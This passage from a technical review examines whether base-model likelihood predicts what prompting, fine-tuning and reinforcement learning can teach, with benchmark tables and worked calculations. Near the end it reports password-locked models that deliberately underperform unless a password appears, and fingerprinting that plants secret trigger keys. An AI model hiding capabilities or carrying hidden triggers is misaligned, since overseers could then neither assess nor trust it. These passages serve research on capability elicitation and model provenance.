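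Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their theory, each pretraining document follows a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and the model must infer which concept a prompt follows. Given lines saying that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". This list is unusual text because a biography normally goes from a nationality to an occupation, not to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still settles on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided each example's evidence for the right concept outweighs the confusion caused by the unusual format. They also assume that the model learned the right concept in pretraining.

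Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the log-odds formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled prompts with up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as a person with some trait, such as narcissism, would answer them. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that person would. The probability followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and the predicted and observed numbers of examples needed for even odds had a correlation of 0.97. Steering the model's activations towards the trait shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the prior would.

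However, each further example added less evidence than the one before. If the total evidence in the worked example grew with the square root of the number of demonstrations, reaching even odds would take about 21 demonstrations instead of five. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the prior to the curves rather than measuring it separately, and their model was already instruction-tuned. The results support the shape of the formula, but they don't show that a base model's likelihood for a behaviour predicts how many examples it will need.

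Wolf and colleagues consider a model that is a mixture of components, one of which shows some behaviour. They prove that if this component has non-zero weight and differs enough from the rest, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as the component does. The prompt's length need only grow with the logarithm of one over the component's weight. The result does not cover how to find the prompt.

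### Three examples against a tuned model

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tried to turn base models into assistants with a single fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. The prompt described how an assistant should behave and gave three example answers, each of which opened warmly, listed its points and ended with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The prompt raised the average for Llama-2-70B from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the official chat version's 4.67. Mistral-7B with the prompt also beat its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, while Llama-2-7B fell just short of its own, 4.33 to 4.47.

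The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary examples in a plain style and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18, which was 1.3 points below the tuned model. Lin and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.1 with the prompt they settled on. They expected tuning to remain necessary for tasks such as coding, mathematics and acting as an agent.

A prompted base model can get good grades and still give different answers from the tuned model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compares the answers directly and concludes that current tuning methods "capture but do not extend" the useful part of what a base model can write. The researchers gave base models prompts of increasing detail and measured how many word stems the replies shared with the chat model's reply. For Llama-2-7B on open-ended questions, the best prompt reached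 an overlap of 0.33, while the chat model's own replies overlapped with each other by 0.34. On controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question, so it gave the base model part of the content it was supposed to have already. Lake and colleagues also took the closest of five prompted replies but averaged over all pairs of chat replies, which favours the prompted model. They tested open models of at most 7 billion parameters.

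Their other findings suggest that tuning does change the length and balance of replies. On the controversial questions, the chat model's replies averaged 412 words and often presented both sides. The base model's replies averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. Lin and colleagues' prompt raised the base model's average to 203 words. Lake and colleagues interpret the long answers as combinations of information that the base model spreads over several samples. But even if every point is natural for the base model, the complete answer may not be, because an answer that combines five likely points can itself be very unlikely.

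### Where prompting falls short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three-example prompt on more base models, using MT-Bench, which grades a reply and then a follow-up reply from 1 to 10.

| Model | First reply, prompted | First reply, tuned | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
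| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt did about as well as tuning on Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had used, but not on most of the others. Follow-up replies were especially poor, partly because the prompt contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each of its three examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

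A modest search for examples also closed much of the gap on first replies. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and then searched for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, about two thirds of the way to the tuned model's 8.27. Adding examples at random helped less, and the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. The mixture picture predicts a plateau, since more examples can change little once nearly all the weight is on the assistant. A plateau below the tuned model's score could mean that tuning added something the mixture lacked, or that the examples put the weight on a mediocre assistant.

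The examples affected more than the tone of the responses. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers in the six-example prompt by one place, so that each followed the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. When they removed the questions and kept only the answers, the model still scored 6.98. This fits the Bayesian account, because mismatched pairs are evidence of a writer who doesn't answer the question.

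With the same 3 to 30 examples, prompting Llama-3.1-8B produced better first replies than fine-tuning it, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more examples to match the best prompted score. On Mistral-7B, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. Fine-tuning gave better follow-up replies on both models, even though its examples had only one turn.

### A prompt that failed

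Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, report a much clearer advantage for training over prompting. They wanted answers that sound natural when read aloud, and counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where shorter words and sentences score higher. When they prompted the models for a conversational tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, between 23% and 46% of replies passed, depending on the model. After fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, more than 97% passed for all three models. With only 100 examples, 90% to 95% passed under the best settings.

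Marquardt and Brule's three "base" models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two small commercial OpenAI models, all of which had already been instruction-tuned. They report one hand-written prompt of 75 words, with no example answers and no search for a better prompt, but their training set contained only answers that scored at least 75. One prompted reply about software pipelines had only three short sentences and still scored 34, presumably because of its long words. Examples would have conveyed the required vocabulary better than a number, and the obvious missing comparison was a prompt that included a few of the training answers. The sponsor, Restack, sells software for deploying fine-tuned models.

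Even taken at face value, the result shows only that prompting was unreliable, not that the model was incapable of the behaviour. If the same pass rates held for every question, the closest policy that always passes would be only 0.8 to 1.5 nats from the prompted model, and drawing five replies and keeping the most readable would pass between 73% and 95% of the time. The real distance is probably larger and the real pass rate lower, because some questions need technical words. Still, a target this close should take little training, and 100 examples were often enough.

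### What a failed prompt can show

The highest probability anyone has reached by prompting is a lower limit on what prompting can reach. A prompt that works without containing the answer therefore shows that the behaviour is available in the base model, but a prompt that fails doesn't show that it's unavailable, because people may have missed a better one. Few people would have guessed that the two-token opening ending in "Okay" would nearly double Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on maths problems.

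Small base models also follow instructions poorly, and may continue a request instead of answering it. A model that ignores a request for couplets may still be able to write them. Prompting with examples is usually a better test. With Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that the written rules in the three-example prompt made no clear difference, while each added example tended to improve the first reply.

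Failure to find a prompt that elicits a behaviour is more informative when the same search has found working prompts for similar behaviours in the same model. If some of 100 candidate prompts produce limericks and sonnets but none produce couplets, couplets are probably harder for that model. If none produce any verse, the problem is more likely to be the search or the model's ability to follow prompts.

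### Reporting the baseline

A useful report of the baseline would give the best prompt found, its length, the search effort and the KL divergence remaining between the prompted model and the fine-tuned one. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, it would list a prompt with six examples, its length in tokens, and a search over 100 candidates for the first added example and fewer for the next two. The prompt's score should come from questions not used in the search. Zhao and colleagues chose their examples by MT-Bench score, and the gain was less consistent on a second benchmark.

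The decoding settings belong in the report too. At temperature 0 and with a penalty on repeated words, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the three-example prompt. Someone who changed the prompt and the settings together could attribute to the prompt an improvement that came mostly from the settings.

For a fine-tuned model π, the remaining divergence is KL(π‖π0(· | c, x)). Subtracting it from the full distance gives the part that the prompt accounts for:

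KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖π0(· | c, x)) = Eπ[ ln ( π0(y | c, x) / π0(y | x) ) ].

The right-hand side is the average number of nats by which the prompt raises the log-probability of the fine-tuned model's responses. The earlier example policy, which closes every reply with "Does that answer your question?", is 9.9 nats from the base model. If an instruction makes the base model use that phrase half the time, and the replies that use it otherwise match the target's, the remaining divergence is 0.7 nats. The instruction then accounts for 9.2 nats, or 93% of the distance. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called "context strength", in a small theoretical model of training. It runs from 0, where the context does not help, to 1, where the context alone produces the desired policy.

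The divergence that remains after prompting can be zero before training starts. This is the case in context distillation, where developers train a model to match its own prompted version by minimizing the KL divergence between them. Training then only removes the need for the prompt. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces the method to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues.

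Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how far prompting and fine-tuning each move a model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software call for 42% of requests. When the prompt included a correct demonstration for the same request, it succeeded every time. The prompted model was 0.68 nats from the original, and a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. Prompting apparently avoided some of the incidental changes that imitation causes, although a demonstration for the same request nearly gives the model the answer.

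Those figures also show why a report should state how it calculated the divergence. If a model succeeds 42% of the time, a policy that always succeeds must diverge from it by at least −ln 0.42, or 0.87 nats. A divergence of 0.68 is therefore too small if both figures describe whole responses sampled in the same way. The success rate may come from sampling at a different temperature, or the divergence may not cover the whole response.

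## Whether coverage by the base model predicts what reinforcement learning can reach

On-policy reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model samples. This is the best reason to expect base-model likelihood to predict what training can reach. Suppose a run samples 160 responses to each training problem, eight in each of 20 passes. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the run will almost certainly include a success to reward. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of any success is 15%, and at one in a million it is 0.016%, unless training on other problems raises the rate first. Training can also penalize failures, but that only makes them less likely and doesn't specifically favor the right answer.

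### Coverage as a tail, KL as an average

Chen and colleagues, whose graph-reasoning experiment came up earlier, define a coverage profile for a target policy π:

CovN(π‖π0) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ≥ N ],

where y is a response drawn from the target. It is the share of the target's responses that are at least N times as probable under the target as under the base model. The name is a little misleading, because a high value means that the base model covers the target badly. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio.

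When the target policy is the base model conditioned on a behaviour A, every response to a prompt x has the ratio 1/P0(A | x), so the profile CovN is the share of prompts on which P0(A | x) is at most 1/N. On those prompts, N samples from the base model will often contain no example of A.

Two targets can have the same KL divergence and very different coverage. Suppose the base model shows an "even" behaviour once in 1,000 responses on every prompt. It shows a "patchy" behaviour every time on 90% of prompts, and once in 10^30 responses on the other 10%. The closest policy that always shows the even behaviour has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the base model. For the patchy behaviour, the divergence is zero on 90% of prompts and ln 10^30, or 69 nats, on the other 10%, so the average is also 6.9 nats.

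| Samples per prompt (N) | CovN, even | Prompts on which it appears | CovN, patchy | Prompts on which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0% | almost 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 million | 0% | almost 100% | 10% | 90% |

The patchy behaviour is far easier to reach with ten samples per prompt, but the even behaviour is easier with 10,000, because no realistic number of samples will produce the patchy behaviour on the last tenth of the prompts.

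KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues prove that CovN is at most KL(π‖π0) / (ln N − 1) for N ≥ e. For 6.9 nats and N = 10,000, this bound is 84%, which is of little use when the true values are 0% and 10%. Someone who knew only the KL divergence would need about 3 × 10^30 samples to guarantee that no more than 10% of the target stayed uncovered, and the patchy behaviour comes close to needing that many.

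They also prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. With a pass-or-fail reward and a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target policy's success rate by an amount of the same order as CovN. Poor coverage of one policy does not necessarily rule out success, however, because another policy that earns the same reward may be well covered. For example, the mixed policy that borrowed tokens on AIME problems was very far from the base model, yet the base model could solve most of those problems by itself with enough attempts. Predicting what sampling can find therefore requires measuring coverage for the policy closest to the base model that meets the requirement.

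Coverage can be good even when KL divergence is enormous. In Chen and colleagues' simplest example, there are only two possible responses, and one is rare. If the training data happen not to include the rare one, the trained model gives it zero probability, and the KL divergence from the data to the model is infinite. But CovN is only the frequency of the rare response, because the model covers the other one. Length can have a similar effect. If a model gets 1% of texts badly wrong at every token, doubling the length of the texts doubles those errors' contribution to the KL divergence but still leaves 1% of the texts uncovered.

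In the graph task, KL divergence grew with sequence length, but coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length. During training, KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N about as well as KL divergence did for small N, and better for large N. These results come from one synthetic task, where the researchers knew the target's probabilities. Nobody knows them for most real tasks, so coverage is usually harder to measure than P0(A).

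### What coverage costs a learner

Scoring responses takes resources in reinforcement learning, unlike in best-of-N with a free checker. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that a learner can succeed with few scores even if coverage is poor, but that it must still generate many samples.

They summarize coverage by the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the best penalized policy's probability and the reference model's. Call it C. Any learner that can use the model only by sampling from it needs at least on the order of

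min { C, exp(Rmax/β) }

samples, where Rmax is the highest possible reward. With Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1, the second term is about 22,000, as in the log-odds formula. A learner that simply samples from its current policy may also need that many scores. An active learner, which looks for the most informative responses to score, can manage with a number that depends on how many features describe the responses and not on C. It still has to find those responses.

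The bound holds in the worst case even if the learner can sample from any fine-tuned version of the model. It applies to a simplified class of models in which training only reweights a fixed set of features, and it excludes learners that get responses from another source, such as a teacher or a textbook. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring in steps can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. This could greatly reduce the work required, because each token of the random string has a probability of 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 10^47 for the whole string.

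### Base models with many attempts

If reinforcement learning mostly makes responses the base model can already produce more frequent, the base model should solve any problem the trained model solves, given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions had learned from maths problems through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

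The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all six maths tests. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Programming and visual problems gave similar results, though those runs started from instruction-tuned models. However, a model that had imitated the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

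Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The comparison of solved problems is much better evidence for this than their finding that a base model gave its trained version's responses a high average probability per token. That test used only two problems, and an average can be high even when one token is improbable.

In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token but solved after training. When sampled, the base model solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

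The base model already solved these 29 problems 23.5% of the time on average, so training had plenty of successes to reward, and the result is weak evidence about hard problems. Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain in another model came from putting answers in a format the grader could read. But when they continued training that model for 2,000 steps, its accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

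A controlled experiment makes it easier to tell whether a strategy is new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers taught copies of a small model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to do either at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

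After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copy that could use both strategies scored at least 95%, because it learned which one suited each kind of problem. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Neither acquired the missing strategy, but training made the one each already had more reliable on problems longer than any in the demonstrations. The runs lasted at most 1,000 updates and included a KL penalty, so a longer run, or one with a weaker penalty, might have achieved more.

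### Getting the gain by sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to match reinforcement learning without training or reward, using the same sharpened sampling as the AIME experiment described earlier.

Sharpened sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%. The first letter is "b" 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises that to 83%. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power instead makes the first letter "a" 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely complete response. Sharpening whole responses can therefore favour a less likely opening when a highly probable continuation follows it.

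There are too many possible responses to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their algorithm writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the rewrite by comparing the two versions' probabilities under the base model. It attempts ten rewrites before adding the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

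| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on maths, and low temperature alone recovered 67%. With several attempts per problem, the sharpened sampler solved more problems than the GRPO model. On these tests, the base model's likelihoods were a good guide to which responses were right. Sharpening's largest reported advantage over GRPO, 73.2% to 13.4% on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3%. Sharpening brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems, so it can't account for everything that training does.

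### Problems the base model never solved

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. On some tasks, the starting model never answered correctly in their tests, while the trained model always did. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the result as continued expansion on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others. NVIDIA reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, an article on a follow-up project, that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to fall.

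Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of expansion in *MATH-Beyond*. They started with 53,682 competition problems at high-school level and removed those that had ambiguous answers or that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. From the rest, they kept a sample whose answers a stronger model could reproduce. They then ran 21 open models for 1,024 attempts each per problem and kept the 181 problems that at least one model never solved. A trained model's expansion rate is the share of its base model's failures that it solves within 1,024 attempts.

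| Trained model | Method | Base model's failures | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 116 | 66% |

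The contrast fits the earlier toy model, in which improbability hinders reinforcement learning far more than imitation. But the models also have different starting points and training data, so the comparison isn't clean. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork did better than the other three because its training encouraged more exploration. The second version of ProRL solved only two more problems than the first, so these figures are weak evidence about the value of longer training.

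Even the small expansion rates may be inflated by chance. If a base model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, it fails 1,024 attempts in a row 36% of the time, and a fresh batch of 1,024 then has a 64% chance of solving the problem. An unchanged base model would show some "expansion" too. Running the base model again on the problems it failed would measure how much of the 5 to 10% comes from chance. Chance can hardly explain rates of 59% and 66%.

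### Are the crossovers real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, raises a statistical problem with the evidence that trained models fall behind their base models at large k. A pass@k curve reuses the same samples for every k, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one, with a margin of error that holds for the whole curve at once. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used appeared to fall behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of the four crossings passed the test, and that one failed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

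The limit on response length also matters, because base models write longer, less focused responses that are cut off more often. For DeepScaleR on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the starting model's responses and 12% of the trained model's.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The ProRL model led its starting model by 11.4 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128 attempts. DeepScaleR reversed similarly, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. In separate runs from one small base model, every version trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained by imitation stayed ahead.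 Some models trained with reinforcement learning therefore do fall behind their starting models when given many attempts, but this doesn't hold in general.

The strongest evidence against likelihood as a predictor comes from two AIME problems, each of which the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The log-odds formula for penalized training would give both the same final success rate.

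One likely reason is how the model spreads probability across the wrong answers. Suppose it gives the right answer 11% of the time, and training has the side effect of squaring every answer's probability and rescaling. If 89 wrong answers have 1% each, the right answer rises to 58%. If one wrong answer has 60% and the rest are scattered, the right answer falls to 3%. P0(A) is the same in both cases. Yang found the second pattern in the problems that training lost. Almost all the responses ended normally, and they converged on a single wrong answer, often the one the base model already gave most. Giving the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually did not lead it to the right answer.

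These lost problems were only 2 or 3% of those the base model could solve, but they accounted for the whole deficit at large k. After training, the model solved most of the other problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts two to seven times as often. Base-model likelihood therefore seems to predict whether training has anything to reward much better than it predicts how much the model will improve on a particular problem.

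### What pass@k can show

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight success rate on a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model worse at others. In their run, extending training from five passes to 20 raised accuracy on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solved to unsolved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, which a single average doesn't show.

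A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, particularly when k is small. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised pass@32, whereas the same training after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it. The paper calls the first result an expansion of the model's distribution. But raising the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in 100 lifts pass@32 from 3% to 28%, even though the model could already solve that problem given enough samples.

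Lucky guesses can make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. This rules out guessing as the main explanation, though the AIME sample is tiny. Their programming results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a guess will rarely pass a set of unit tests.

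Failures are also ambiguous. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about one in 340, but it could be one in 1,000 or one in 10^30. A training run could plausibly sample a success by chance at the first rate, but not at the second. A standard language model gives every response some probability, so the claim that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model is trivially true with unlimited samples. The claim is only substantive for a specified number of samples.

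If the sharpening view is right, the base model should already have solved the newly solved problems often enough for the training run to sample correct solutions. Expansion rates should also fall towards zero as researchers give the base model more attempts, a better prompt and enough room to finish. The opposite view requires at least one problem that the base model solves far too rarely for the run to have sampled a success, but that the trained model solves reliably and with correct reasoning.

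Counting successes can't measure such a low base rate, but the importance sampling described earlier might, using samples from the trained model. A result near one in 1,000 would be evidence for sharpening. A result near one in 10^12 would be harder to interpret, because the estimate would miss any solutions that the trained model no longer produces.

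## Where sequence likelihood misjudges reachability

The base model's success rate largely determines whether on-policy reinforcement learning can get started. It predicts less well how much training other methods need to teach a behaviour. Some very improbable behaviours can be taught with only a few examples, while some that seem almost learned are hard to make reliable.

### An arbitrary output from a few examples

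On-policy training cannot reach the random ten-token string, which has a log-likelihood of −108 nats, but imitation supplies the string and only has to teach a single rule that applies to every prompt.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes training something similar so that a publisher can later prove that someone else's model derives from its own. The researchers made ten secret keys from jumbled characters and taught models to answer each one with the Japanese word for hedgehog. They used at most 60 examples, including 50 ordinary instructions to protect the model's other behaviour. Training a 13-billion-parameter model took under a minute on one GPU. Six examples were enough for a single key. In the most durable version, which adds a small module to the network, all 11 models still gave the secret answer after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of unrelated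 examples.

"Hedgehog" is a real word, so it is far more probable than the random string, but models can learn random text too. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained models on the same random string 100 times. Their accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then rose to 100%. They learned the tokens in no particular order, which fits the earlier assumption that imitation can raise the probability of every token in a string at once.

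In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a given text. This worked for up to 792 tokens of random words or 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose. The vector supplied roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits in each case, so the limit depended on how improbable the text was, not on its length. Likelihood is therefore a good measure of how much the vector has to store, but even a very improbable string takes little storage, and the random string needs only 156 bits. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) warns that such a vector may work by brittle steering, without giving the model information it can use flexibly, which hardly matters for a fixed string but would matter for a skill.

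Learning an unrelated output for every input is much harder. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), a small model needed 1,000 passes through the data to reproduce 87.8% of randomly chosen outputs, and its accuracy on new inputs never rose. The coin-toss target from earlier is hard to learn for the same reason, although it is much closer to the base model than the random string.

Program length, which counts a rule only once, and excess description length are both better than likelihood at ranking the fixed string and the coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) represents a quantity similar to excess description length as the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. On new prompts, the loss for the fixed string can fall to almost zero within a few examples, while the loss for the coin tosses stays flat.

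### Skills hidden by earlier training

A model can also have a skill that it almost never shows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

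On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance in coding and in explaining faults in code, but did worse in maths, where Pythia-1B was so weak that the locked model seldom produced a good solution to reward. It failed when the locked model drew its tokens from a fixed random distribution. Low likelihood was therefore a sign that reinforcement learning would struggle, but not that imitation would.

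Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though still not much. They caution that they had deliberately trained the hidden skills, so skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover.

Ordinary training can hide knowledge by accident. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half the old data restored accuracy to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on how long the new training had lasted.

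In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. They taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only the second group's. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly returned even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

In a simplified model with the same pattern, fine-tuning shifted the internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, which favoured the new kind of answer. Even when recall was lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the first group's answers for most of that group's facts. Undoing the shift restored recall almost entirely. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts.

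Suppose a shift like this lowers the log-odds of each of 1,000 correct answers by 10 nats. If each answer had a probability of 90%, it now has a probability of 0.04%. The total log-likelihood falls by nearly 8 nats for every answer, although a single correction would reverse the whole shift. A better test of reachability is to fine-tune on a few demonstrations and measure success on questions they didn't cover.

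### Known steps that the model never combines

A complete solution may be improbable because the model can't combine steps that it can perform separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before training. *Full-solution support* is how readily the base model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable k. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably it performs each step when the prompt names the operation and supplies the state it applies to. One unreliable step can spoil a whole solution, so the score for a problem x is the lowest success rate among its steps:

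c(x) = min { q1, …, qm }.

If a model does well on both the single steps and the full problems, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make its existing solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but rarely produces a complete solution, it needs help combining them. If it does poorly on both, it may first have to learn a missing skill. If it solves the problems but fails the tests of single steps, it has probably found another method, or the tests are wrong.

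Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem uses two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

Qu gave three small models different amounts of practice with the operations, then 150 updates of GRPO with a reward only for fully correct work. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of 150 new problems solved per attempt, and the second is the percentage solved within 64 attempts. The arrow separates results before and after reinforcement learning, and the later results are averages over three runs.

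| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 / 3.3 → 17.2 / 37.6 | 0.1 / 2.0 → 23.4 / 24.2 | 0.5 / 9.3 → 39.9 / 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 → 47.6 / 50.0 | 0 / 0 → 0 / 0 |
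| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 / 18.0 → 45.2 / 48.2 | 54.8 / 63.3 → 97.9 / 99.1 | 4.6 / 7.3 → 31.1 / 32.2 |
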